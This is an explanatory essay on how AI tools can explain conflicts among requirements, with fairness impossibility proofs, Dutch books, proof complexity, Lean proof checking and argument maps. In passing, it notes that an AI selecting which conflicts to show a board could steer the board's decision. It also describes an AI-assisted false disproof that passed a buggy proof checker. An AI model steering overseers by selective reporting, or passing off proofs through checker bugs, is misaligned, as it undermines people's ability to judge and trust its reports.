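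*Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes how programs usually look for all the conflicts. The program tries many starting lists of wishes. If a list is impossible, the program shrinks it to a minimal conflict, as the deletion algorithm does. If the list is possible, the program adds wishes until no more fit, and the wishes left over form a minimal repair.

The equipment example also shows that a long list of conflicts may explain little. All 252 conflicts arise because there is only enough money for four pieces, and a person who knows this doesn't need the list. Someone who reads the list without knowing the budget would have to guess it. An AI that shows the board only a few of hundreds of conflicts also decides which ones the board thinks about, and could use that choice to steer the board.

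### Planning with a list of conflicts

Several experiments have tested whether people make better choices when a program shows them which of their goals conflict. In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022) gave people three planning problems, with 100 participants for each. The problems were driving family members to activities and shopping during a parent's afternoon, delivering packages with limited fuel, and collecting data with a rover on Mars. Each had 13 to 15 goals that could not all be achieved. Participants chose some goals, and a planner either produced a plan that achieved them or reported that none existed. The goals were worth points, and participants earned more money for plans that scored more points.

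Half of the participants could also ask questions, such as why a plan left out a certain goal. The program answered by listing the goals they would have to give up to include it. In the problem about a parent's afternoon, people with these explanations found better plans throughout the experiment. In the delivery problem, they were significantly ahead from about the fifteenth minute. In the Mars problem, the difference was not significant, even among people who had used the tool before.

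The comparison may somewhat overstate how much the explanations helped. The researchers excluded people who had access to the explanations but never asked a question, and could not apply the same filter to the other group. Those who remained in the explanation group may therefore have been more diligent on average. Still, the results for the first two problems suggest that people can use this information. The Mars problem had 102 minimal conflicts, compared with 25 and 37 in the other two, so explanations may help less when there are more conflicts, but it was also the least familiar of the three.

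Fouilhé and colleagues then asked whether talking with a language model about conflicts helps. They gave 131 people another family afternoon to plan, with 19 goals, 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal repairs. Each goal was worth one to three points, and the best plan scored 27 out of 37. It left out six goals, including a drink with friends that was worth three points. Neither the planner nor the language model was given the points. Participants could use them to find out what was possible, but had to decide for themselves what to give up, as the clinic's board does.

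In one group, 65 people chose from a fixed set of questions and received answers that listed the conflicts or repairs in standard sentences. In the other, 66 people typed questions in their own words or picked from suggestions. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each question for the program that held the conflicts and put the program's answer into ordinary language. Everyone practised on a smaller problem first and then had 15 minutes for the larger one.

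People who got standard answers scored 20.5 on average, and people who talked to the language model scored 20.8, which is not a significant difference. Nine people in the first group and ten in the second found the best plan. The second group rated the explanations as more helpful, but judging by their plans, there is little reason to think they understood the conflicts better.

In the conversational group, people who asked more questions tended to find better plans, with a correlation of 0.33. There was no significant correlation in the group that got standard answers. Asking the model may have helped, or more careful people may have both asked more and planned better. If carefulness alone explained the correlation, we would expect it in both groups, unless people with standard answers also asked more when they were stuck. We can't tell which explanation is right from this study, because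 people chose how many questions to ask.

The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the model, GPT-4.1-mini, had translated 91 correctly. In most of the others, it asked for a clarification it did not need, or answered from the earlier conversation when it should have looked up the conflicts. A current model would probably do better, since GPT-4.1-mini dates from April 2025. Nobody measured whether the model's summaries of the conflicts were accurate. This is a serious gap, because a person facing 224 conflicts will mostly see summaries.

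Fouilhé and colleagues also did not include a group without explanations, because the earlier experiment had shown that explanations help. But in that experiment the benefit was not significant for the problem with the most conflicts, and the new problem had more than twice as many conflicts. Explanations may have helped both groups in the new study, or neither.

### People often change more than they have to

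Once people know about a conflict, a program might offer them the smallest change that ends it. Many theories of how a rational person should revise beliefs recommend this. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, tested whether people do it. They gave 62 people short puzzles and asked them to explain what was going on. In one puzzle, worried people find it difficult to concentrate, and Alice was worried but did not find it difficult to concentrate.

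In 83% of the explanations that the researchers could classify, people questioned the general rule, for example by suggesting that some people cope well with worry. In the rest, they said that Alice had not been worried. Vasileiou and Yeoh count only the second answer as a minimal change, because the general rule also supports conclusions about many other people. But dropping the rule is also a minimal repair in the sense used for the clinic, since removing that one statement ends the conflict. The 83% is therefore evidence of which statement people prefer to give up, not that they gave up more statements than necessary.

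A second experiment, with 60 people, comes closer to showing that. Some of its puzzles added another rule, that worried people have insomnia, which had no part in the conflict. Participants received an explanation, supposedly from a trustworthy source, and said which statements they would keep, drop or alter. They changed about 1.7 statements on average, though one would have been enough. The extra changes seem sensible, since someone who copes well enough to concentrate may also sleep well. In other puzzles Alice neither had insomnia nor found it difficult to concentrate, and people changed about two statements, which is no more than necessary if they still believed Alice was worried.

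These puzzles were about beliefs, and the participants had no stake in them, so wishes may be different. But a board that learns why its fairness wishes conflict could easily reconsider more than one of them. It might decide that it never cared about equal error rates, and ask for a tool that finds as many ill patients as possible. An AI that automatically applied the smallest repair would keep wishes that the board no longer holds.

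### What a list of conflicts leaves on trust

A list of conflicting wishes doesn't show people that the wishes really conflict, though sometimes they can see it for themselves. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) lists ten minimal conflicts among eleven wishes for two delivery trucks. Two of the wishes, delivering a package to the post office and delivering the same package to the packing station, obviously conflict.

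Another conflict in the list is between keeping the red truck off a certain road and using the same truck for two particular packages. The wishes themselves don't explain why a planner can't satisfy both, because the reason lies in the map and in how much fuel each truck has. In both cases, the tool's answer is that having one wish means giving up the other. Eifler and colleagues leave the question of why goals conflict for future work. When they asked participants who had received no explanations what they would have liked, 14% of the answers were about the rules of the problem, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up. A person who is unsure of the rules can't judge whether a conflict is real.

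The list is even less reliable if a language model decides what is possible. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, studied questions such as why a degree planner recommends a course on cybersecurity rather than one on computational finance. They found that a language model working alone may call an alternative impossible when it isn't, or mention constraints but leave out the ones that matter. Their system adds the student's alternative to the problem as a constraint and uses a solver to find a minimal conflict, which the language model only has to put into words. The resulting explanations gave more of the relevant reasons and contained fewer errors.

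Solvers are much more reliable than language models at this, but Bleukx and colleagues point to numerous reports of solvers giving wrong answers. They also note that a minimal conflict can be too large for a person to follow, even though every constraint in it is necessary. A user may then know which forty requirements conflict without understanding why.

The deletion algorithm has at least reduced what the clinic's board has to take on trust. Whenever the solver found that some wishes could be met together, it could produce a tool that meets them, which the board can check itself. If the solver had wrongly reported that wishes 2 and 3 alone conflict, the tool in the first row of the table would have refuted it. The solver also reported two conflicts, one among all four wishes and one among the three fairness wishes. If the second report is right, the first must be too, because adding a wish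 can't make an impossible list possible. So the only claim the board still has to take on trust is that no tool meets all three fairness wishes.

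## Proofs and certificates that can be checked

The only claim the board still has to take on trust is that no tool meets all three fairness wishes. It can reject any single tool with one check. For example, the tool that flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy in both groups fails wish 1. But the board needs a proof to rule out every tool, including those nobody has built yet.

The same gap exists for most lists of requirements. *The KB paradigm and its application to interactive configuration* (Van Hertum, Dasseville and colleagues, 2016) is about software that helps people put together a product under constraints, such as a set of programs for an office computer. Checking a finished configuration is in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows polynomially with their size. Deciding whether any valid configuration exists is in NP, the class of problems in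 which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence is the configuration itself, so if the answer is "no", there is nothing to show and the user needs another kind of evidence.

Van Hertum and colleagues give an example with five programs. Office costs 30 and needs Windows, which costs 60. LaTeX, a typesetting program, costs 10 and needs Linux, which costs 20. A computer with both operating systems also needs a dual-boot program, which costs 40. Suppose a manager with a budget of 150 wants Office and LaTeX. Office needs Windows and LaTeX needs Linux, so the manager also needs the dual-boot program, and the total is 160. This argument shows that none of the 32 combinations of the five programs works, without checking each one. Van Hertum and colleagues point out that even users who know every constraint can't foresee all the consequences of their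 choices, and the manager may well have expected 150 to be enough.

### The clinic's conflict in numbers

The proof for the clinic only requires counting. With 1,000 people in each group, 500 are ill in group A and 200 in group B. Suppose a tool meets wishes 1 and 2. In both groups, its precision (the share of flagged people who are ill) is 80%, and it misses 20% of the ill people.

| | Group A | Group B |
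|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people the tool catches | 400 | 160 |
| Everyone it flags, if 80% of them are ill | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy people it falsely flags | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy people in the group | 500 | 800 |
| Share of the healthy it falsely flags | 20% | 5% |

The tool fails wish 3. Group A has more ill people to catch, so the same precision allows more false alarms there. It also has fewer healthy people, so a larger share of them get false alarms.

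A sceptical board member might ask whether other percentages would work. Let p be the share of a group who are ill, and N the number of people in it. The tool catches N × p × (1 − miss rate) of the ill. For each ill person it flags, it also flags (1 − precision) / precision healthy ones, which is a quarter of a person when the precision is 80%. Multiplying these gives the number of false alarms, and dividing by the number of healthy people, N × (1 − p), gives the false-alarm rate:

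false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

For any tool that meets wishes 1 and 2, the last two factors are the same in both groups. The first factor is 1 in group A and ¼ in group B, so the false-alarm rate in group A is four times the rate in group B. The two rates can be equal only if both are zero.

This step uses the premise that every available tool raises some false alarms and catches some of the ill. Without false alarms, the false alarm rate is zero in both groups and there is no conflict. A tool that flags a tenth of the healthy and none of the ill also meets all three wishes, but it is useless. In both groups, its positive results are always wrong, it misses everyone who is ill, and it falsely flags the same share of the healthy. Its precision is zero, so the formula would divide by zero. An early version of *Fair prediction with disparate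 impact* (2016), the paper that made the formula well known, states the condition that precision and the share of ill people are both strictly between 0 and 1.

The board only needs to know that the illness is more common in one group than in the other, so it does not have to trust the exact figures. If 45% of group A and 25% of group B were ill, the false-alarm rates would still differ by a factor of about 2.5.

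The final version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the formula to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. The program's maker replied that the label meant the same for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differ, a program whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups must have unequal false-alarm rates, unequal miss rates, or both. If the miss rates are also equal, the formula gives a false-alarm rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Chouldechova adds that fairness is a social and ethical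 concept, so the formula can't determine which measure people should give up.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. In the clinic's case, the probabilities should be accurate within each group, ill people should get the same average probability in both groups, and so should healthy people. A tool can meet all three requirements only if it predicts perfectly or the illness is equally common in both groups.

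A tool that finds half of the ill and never flags a healthy person is another exception that the clinic's wishes allow. It fails Kleinberg and colleagues' first condition because its negative results mean different things in the two groups. Among the people it does not flag, one in three is ill in group A and one in nine in group B. The tool still meets wish 1, which covers only positive results. A board that noticed this might want to add a wish about negative results.

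Any two of the three wishes can still be met, as the AI's example tools showed when it dropped one wish at a time. Adjusting the tool for one group, as a manufacturer might offer to do, does not meet all three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example with a risk score and two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people have the condition to be predicted. With the same cut-off for everyone, the false-alarm rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the cut-off for the second group brings both of its error rates to within two points of the first group's. By the formula, however, a positive result in the second group is then right only about 54% of the time, compared with 73% in the first, so the adjusted tool does not meet wish 1.

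The board might still accept a small gap. If precision and miss rates are equal across the clinic's two groups, one group's false-alarm rate is always four times the other's, but the gap in percentage points shrinks as the rates fall. Rates of 20% and 5% are 15 points apart, while rates of 4% and 1% are only three points apart. A tool with the lower rates that misses 20% of the ill would have a precision of about 95%, and there may be no tool that precise on the market. Kleinberg and colleagues prove something similar for scores, where coming close to meeting all three of their conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates of illness.

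### Certificates for other conflicts

A certificate is evidence that makes a claim easy to check, even if the evidence was hard to find. The AI may have spent hours on the clinic's conflict, but a board member can check the proof with a calculator. Other kinds of conflict have certificates too.

One board member preferred scanner X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Suppose she owns Z and will pay a fee of 10 for any swap she prefers. She pays to swap Z for Y, then Y for X, then X for Z. She now has Z again and is 30 poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. If her preferences had fitted a ranking, each swap would have moved her up it, and she could never have returned to Z. The sequence of swaps is therefore a certificate that her preferences conflict. She might refuse the third swap once she saw where it led. That would save her money, but her preferences would still form a cycle. Whether she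 should care about the cycle depends on whether she accepts the rule that preferences ought to fit a ranking.

A set of bets can do the same for probability estimates. Another member thinks there is a 70% chance that scanner X will arrive by June, a 50% chance that Y will, and a 10% chance that both will. If he bets at those odds, he will pay 70 for a ticket worth 100 if X arrives and 50 for one worth 100 if Y arrives. He will also sell, for 10, a ticket that requires him to pay 100 if both arrive. He has then spent 110 overall and can get back at most 100 after paying what he owes, so he loses at least 10 whether one, both or neither of the scanners arrives.

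| By June | Ticket on X | Ticket on Y | Ticket he sold | Result after spending 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives | 0 | 0 | 0 | Loses 110 |
| Only X arrives | 100 | 0 | 0 | Loses 10 |
| Only Y arrives | 0 | 100 | 0 | Loses 10 |
| Both arrive | 100 | 100 | −100 | Loses 10 |

This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses in every outcome. Probabilities that obey the standard rules never allow one. The member's three estimates imply a 110% chance that at least one scanner will arrive, though they looked harmless. Estimates are beliefs, not wishes, but a board that plans around impossible ones may ask for things that cannot happen together.

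For yes-or-no statements, the certificate can be a refutation, a list of lines that ends in a contradiction. Resolution, a common rule for writing refutations, lets us conclude "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P, or R". The manager's request contains the lines "Office" and "no Office, or Windows", which together give "Windows". More steps of the same kind give "Linux" and "dual-boot program". All five programs are now required, which contradicts the line that the budget can't cover all five.

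A program can check a refutation by comparing each new line with the earlier lines it came from. The program needs no information about software or scanners, and it can be short enough for a programmer to read in full. The check works even if the AI that found the refutation is enormous and unreliable.

### When no short proof exists

The clinic was lucky to have a proof that fits on a page. Computer scientists have good reasons to think that some conflicts don't.

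The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly, whereas NP requires such evidence for "yes" answers. Deciding whether a list of yes-or-no statements is inconsistent is in coNP, because the evidence for a "no" is a way to satisfy the whole list. It is also coNP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If every inconsistent list had a quickly checkable proof whose length grew only polynomially with the list, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most computer scientists think they are different, though nobody has proved it.

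If they are right, an AI could establish by a huge search that a long list of wishes is inconsistent, even though no proof exists that a person could read. This would be an example of the gap Christiano worried about between what a system can conclude and what it can justify to someone else. However, the result is about the worst cases as lists grow, so a typical list of forty requirements may still have a short proof.

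In 1985, Armin Haken proved that some simple contradictions have no short refutation by resolution. For example, eleven patients can't each have one of ten beds to themselves. Anyone who can count sees this immediately, but when the problem is written as statements such as "patient 3 has bed 7", the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with the number of beds.

Haken's theorem therefore applies to only one way of writing proofs, and richer systems have short proofs of the same fact. An AI whose refutation is too long to read should look for a shorter way to express it before concluding that the board can't follow the reason. For instance, one sentence about the budget explained all 252 conflicts over the clinic's equipment.

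Some kinds of conflict always have a short certificate. This is true when each wish sets an upper or lower limit on a weighted sum of quantities that can take any value, such as amounts of money. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such wishes conflict exactly when someone can multiply them by suitable numbers and add them up to get a plainly false statement. For example, a board might want to spend at least 70 on staff, at least 40 on equipment and at most 100 on both. Adding the first two wishes gives a total of at least 110, which contradicts the third.

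### Making a computer's proof readable

Research on voting has tested how far people can shorten a proof that a computer found. Theorems in this field often show that several reasonable wishes for a voting rule can't all be met.

A related theorem, about ranking sets of things, has a proof that people can read. A buyer might have to rank sets of scanners, knowing that the supplier will deliver one scanner from the set but not which one. The first rule is that adding a scanner better than everything in a set should make the set better, and adding one worse than everything in it should make it worse. The second is that if one set is better than another, adding the same new scanner to both should not reverse the order. Kannai and Peleg proved in 1984 that no ranking can follow both rules when there are six or more scanners. *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*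 (Geist and Endriss, 2014) gives the proof in about a page.

The scanners are numbered from 1, the best, to 6, the worst. The rules imply that any set is exactly as good as the pair of its best and worst members. Adding the set's middle scanners to its worst one, in rising order of quality, improves the set each time, so the worst and middle scanners together are better than the worst alone. By the second rule, adding the best scanner to both leaves the larger set at least as good as the smaller, so the whole set is at least as good as the pair. The same argument, starting from the best scanner and adding the middle ones in falling order, shows that the whole set is also at most as good as the pair.

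If scanner 3 alone were better than the pair 2 and 5, adding 6 to both would make {3, 6} at least as good as {2, 5, 6}. Filling in the middle members would then make {3, 4, 5, 6} at least as good as {2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. This is impossible, because the second set is the first plus a better scanner. The pair 2 and 5 must therefore be at least as good as 3 alone, and so better than 4 alone. Adding 1 to the pair and to 4, then filling in the middle again, makes {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} at least as good as {1, 2, 3, 4}. This is also impossible, because the first set is the second plus a worse scanner.

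Geist and Endriss used a solver to search for more conflicts of this kind. They took 20 principles from the literature and tried around a million combinations of them, for up to eight objects. They found 84 minimal impossibility theorems, in which dropping any one principle ends the conflict. They also proved that for principles of a certain logical form, a conflict that arises with a few objects arises with any larger number, so checking the small cases was enough. Specialists can evidently miss conflicts in short lists of their own principles, since one of the 84 combinations appeared in a 2000 paper that claimed its principles were consistent. A 2003 correction did not establish that the principles conflict.

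Brandt and Geist (2016), in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving*, turned one of the solver's results into a proof that people can read. It covers voting rules that depend only on which option beats which in majority votes. With five or more options, any such rule will sometimes choose an option when every voter prefers the same other option, or sometimes give a voter a reason to lie, under one standard way of comparing tied results.

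The solver worked on more than three million clauses, each a short either-or statement about a particular case. A program cut these down to 55 that still conflicted, none of which could be dropped without removing the conflict. The same method picked out three of the board's four wishes, but here it was applied to the individual cases that a wish covers. Brandt and Geist then gave the program random samples of cases instead of all of them, and one of the sets it found had only 16 clauses. Samples of 50 or 100 cases worked best, because larger ones tended to give longer proofs.

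Brandt and Geist's software had attached a note to each clause describing the case behind it, such as a voter who would gain by misreporting. They used the notes for the 16 clauses to write an ordinary proof by hand. A reader can check it without trusting the solver or the program that wrote the three million clauses. They recommend writing such a proof because checking the solver's own record would not reveal a mistake in translating the question into clauses. The readable proof also showed that the conflict arises with as few as seven voters, while the general construction had needed up to 19.

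In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), researchers used a solver to test whether a voting rule can always elect an option that beats all the others head to head, if there is one, and also never reward a voter for staying at home. With four options and up to 11 voters, the solver constructed a rule that does both, which serves as a certificate that it is possible. For 12 voters, the certificate is a readable proof, extracted by the researchers, that no rule can do both. An older proof needed 25 voters.

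Some proofs remain long even after they are shortened. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) studies methods that combine several people's rankings into one. Such a method should meet three wishes: it should treat all voters alike, keep any preference that everyone shares, and prevent voters from getting a result closer to their own ranking by lying. For two voters and five options, the problem came to 59,445,060 clauses, and a solver proved in under a minute that no method meets all three wishes. But the smallest proof that Lederer found covers roughly 200 cases, while many earlier proofs of this kind needed fewer than 20. The readable version of one case runs to more than 20 pages, so hardly anyone will read the proof, even though each wish fits in a sentence.

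It is still easy to check that simple methods can satisfy any two of the three wishes, because each of the following fails only one. A method that always returns the same ranking ignores what everyone agrees on. A method that copies a particular voter's ranking doesn't treat voters alike. A method that picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings sometimes rewards lying. To show that no method satisfies all three, Lederer used Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. It checked the theorem directly from the definitions, so nobody has to read the steps in between.

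### What stays on trust when a program checks the proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. AI systems now write formal proofs that are too long for anyone to read. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had generated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician who writes the Xena blog describes trying to check it and running out of memory. The full check required a machine with 96 processor cores, which Anthropic lent. A person could instead check a sample of the steps, but anyone who wants the full check has to trust a program.

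The program that checks a proof can have faults. Lean relies on a small component called the kernel, which must approve every proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. The disproof was false, but the kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the disproof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, and Lean's creators fixed the other an hour after receiving the report.

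Supporters of stored proofs describe them as certificates that a second program can check, but Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI from OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second checker, nanoda, caught all of them. A second checker therefore seems worth having, as long as it is up to date and was written independently. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because it had copied that part of the design.

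Lean's developers have since added stronger protection with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote both the checker and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so users still have to trust that kernel to some extent. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also cause errors, so there is a second version in another programming language.

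*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. The risk from checkers now looks small compared with the other things a board must take on trust.

One of these is the translation, which a proof checker does not test. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem that an AI proved in Lean this year, depends on about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had met nobody who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The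 strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the AI proved it. The board can't reason this way about its conflict, because a mistranslated wish may be what makes a contradiction provable.

The checked proof may also differ from the one that people read. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish between finding any proof that Lean accepts for a given statement and translating a written argument faithfully, step by step. Success at the first does not show that the written argument is correct. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem can still be true, but Lean has not checked the written steps that convinced the reader. A board could be in the same position if the AI gave it a friendly explanation and gave the checker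 a different proof.

Sometimes the checked statement is not the main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena counts about 38 papers whose code does not state the main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

The proof also doesn't establish that its premises are true. The board has to check its own patient records to see whether the illness is more common in group A, and ask manufacturers about false alarms.

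People can still have much to judge after a computer has checked every step of a proof. In 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object in four dimensions. The committee held the material back while it checked whether the proof was correct and gave fair credit to earlier work. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

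Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question for such a problem is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, so the experts had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. They also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests, which a proof checker does not check for. The clinic's board also has to compare what the AI proved with what it announced, but the statement is four sentences long, and the board's members are the experts on what those sentences mean.

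## Argument maps for conflicts that resist formal proof

The board could check the conflict between its fairness wishes by counting patients. Many conflicts between moral or political wishes also depend on claims that nobody can count or prove. Suppose the board now writes a policy for patients who turn out to be ill, and begins with two principles:

- The clinic should respect every choice that a competent patient makes about treatment.
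- The clinic should prevent every choice about treatment that would seriously harm a patient.

The AI reports that the clinic can't always follow both principles. One member disagrees because she thinks an informed patient who refuses treatment gets what he wants, so the refusal doesn't harm him. A proof checker could confirm that the principles conflict if such refusals are harmful, but it can't determine whether they are.

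The AI can still show which claims its conclusion depends on, so that the board can check some of them and judge the rest for itself. An argument map is a diagram of these claims, with the reasons for and objections to each one placed beneath it.

### A map of the two principles

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan et al., 2018) describes the usual conventions for argument maps. Each node holds one claim. A reason is a group of claims that should raise a reader's confidence in the claim above, and an objection is a group that should lower it. Claims belong to the same reason if they support the conclusion only together, while a claim that would support it without the others is a separate reason. If someone rejects one of the claims that work only together, that whole reason fails, but any separate reasons still support the conclusion.

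The conclusion at the top of the AI's map is that the clinic can't both respect every competent choice about treatment and prevent every seriously harmful one. The single reason beneath it consists of four claims that support the conclusion only when taken together.

| Name | Claim | How the board can assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Some patients refuse treatment although they are competent and understand the risks | Check the records and ask their doctors, though "competent" takes some judgement |
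| Harm | Refusing seriously harms some of these patients | The records show who got worse, but whether that is harm when a patient accepted the risk is a matter of judgement |
| No other way | For some of those it harms, the clinic could prevent the refusal only by overriding it | Check whether they still refused after further explanation and other offers |
| Respect | A clinic that overrides a competent patient's refusal does not respect his choice | Judgement, though few people would deny it |

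Getting from these claims to the conclusion requires no judgement. The board can picture one patient for whom all four claims are true. If the clinic lets him refuse treatment, it fails to prevent a harmful choice, and if it treats him anyway, it fails to respect a competent choice.

The map also places objections beneath the claims they challenge. The member's objection to the harm claim is that a patient who gets what he wants isn't harmed, and the reply beneath it is that frightened people sometimes refuse treatment and regret it. The objection to "no other way" is that refusals come from misunderstandings, which a better explanation would clear up. The board can test this objection against its records. If the AI added that some patients stop taking their medicine against advice, that would be a separate reason, because it could support the conclusion even if nobody had ever refused treatment.

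Most of the disagreement is about what "harm" means. If the board means damage to a patient's health, the principles conflict as soon as one refusal does such damage. If it means harm by the patient's own standards, far fewer refusals count as harmful, and the board may be able to keep both principles with little trouble. The AI can't verify which meaning is right, but the board members now know they have to decide between them.

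### Computing which arguments survive

A program can work out which arguments in a dispute survive, using a method that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. The program knows nothing about what the arguments mean. It needs only a list of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, and together these form an argumentation framework. Take three arguments from the board's dispute:

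- Conflict: the principles conflict, because some patients who understand the risks refuse treatment that would save them.
- Misunderstanding: those patients did not really understand, and a better explanation would change their minds. This attacks the conflict argument.
- Record: last year nine patients still refused after a second doctor had explained the risks and tested their understanding. This attacks the misunderstanding argument.

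The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which here is only the record. It then rejects every argument that an accepted argument attacks, which here is the misunderstanding argument. That leaves the conflict argument with no attackers, so the program accepts it. With more arguments, the program would repeat these steps until nothing changed.

The board can redo this on paper, but the result is reliable only if the two lists are. If the AI had left out the record, the program would have accepted the misunderstanding argument and rejected the conflict, even with no error in the computation.

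The method also doesn't settle questions of value. Suppose the board adds two arguments that attack each other. One is that a patient who gets what he wants isn't harmed, which also attacks the conflict argument. The other is that people can want things that harm them. The cautious procedure accepts neither, so it leaves the conflict argument undecided too. Other versions of the method list two consistent positions, one with the conflict and one without it. This describes the board's situation fairly, but the members still have to choose between the two.

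Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) caution in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that using symbols people can read is hardly enough to make systems like these explainable. Someone still has to find out how best to show people the reasoning.

### Trees, text and step lists

Researchers have tested this on systems that store knowledge as logical statements. People write the statements, and a program works out what follows from them, which is sometimes absurd. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that uses statements about cell cultures. Every cell culture contains a cell, and contains only cells. Every cell culture is also a material object, and every material object contains an atom. Every cell is a compound, and nothing is both an atom and a compound.

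Together, these statements imply that there are no cell cultures. A culture would have to contain an atom, but it contains only cells, so that atom would be a cell and therefore a compound, which the last statement rules out. Each statement seems reasonable on its own. The conflict probably arises because "contains" sometimes means the culture's immediate parts and sometimes the parts of those parts.

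A program can find the smallest group of statements responsible for a conflict, much as it did with the board's three fairness wishes, but people may not see how the statements interact. Horridge and colleagues therefore developed ways to add intermediate conclusions to such a group. This produces a short proof, which a program can display as a tree, as running text or one step at a time.

Borgwardt and colleagues gave 16 students with some training in logic four of these proofs, one long and one short in each of two formats, tree and text. The students rated the short proofs as easier in both formats. Many found the long text repetitive. Students with more experience of logic did not favour a different format from the others.

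*In the Hand of the Beholder* (Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger online experiment that measured understanding as well as opinions. The proofs were about invented things, with statements such as "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", so that nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject. Each of the 173 participants saw a fixed tree, a fixed text, a tree whose branches they could open and close, and a text they revealed sentence by sentence. They ranked the trees as easier to understand than the texts, but didn't answer more questions correctly with them. The step-by-step text didn't raise scores either.

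This is weak evidence that the formats are equally good, because the average score was only 2.36 out of 12. If nearly everyone is lost, it is hard to detect whether one format is better. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, describes an easier follow-up with 108 people, but the average was still only 2.30 out of 6. The researchers had also wanted to know whether the best format depends on a person's reasoning ability, but they abandoned that analysis because their test of ability did not predict how well people understood the proofs.

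Other studies suggest that preferences vary and are a poor guide to performance. Siu and colleagues showed people formal rules as text, trees or raw formulas. Participants leaned towards text, but the format made no significant difference to how well they judged the rules. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022), ten experienced users compared proofs from different programs. One style of proof was the favourite in one task but clearly lost in another.

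In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 41 engineers, who reported that inconsistent specifications are hard to find and understand. The researchers then showed 13 engineers at Bosch, a car-parts maker, the raw output of a program that had found an inconsistency, followed by an explanation that named the faulty components, highlighted the clashing parts of the requirements and marked where the system went wrong. The engineers strongly preferred the explanation, and most found it quicker and easier to understand. However, it differed from the raw output in more than layout, and the researchers had designed it themselves. Everyone also saw the raw output first, so some of the improvement may come from having already studied the problem.

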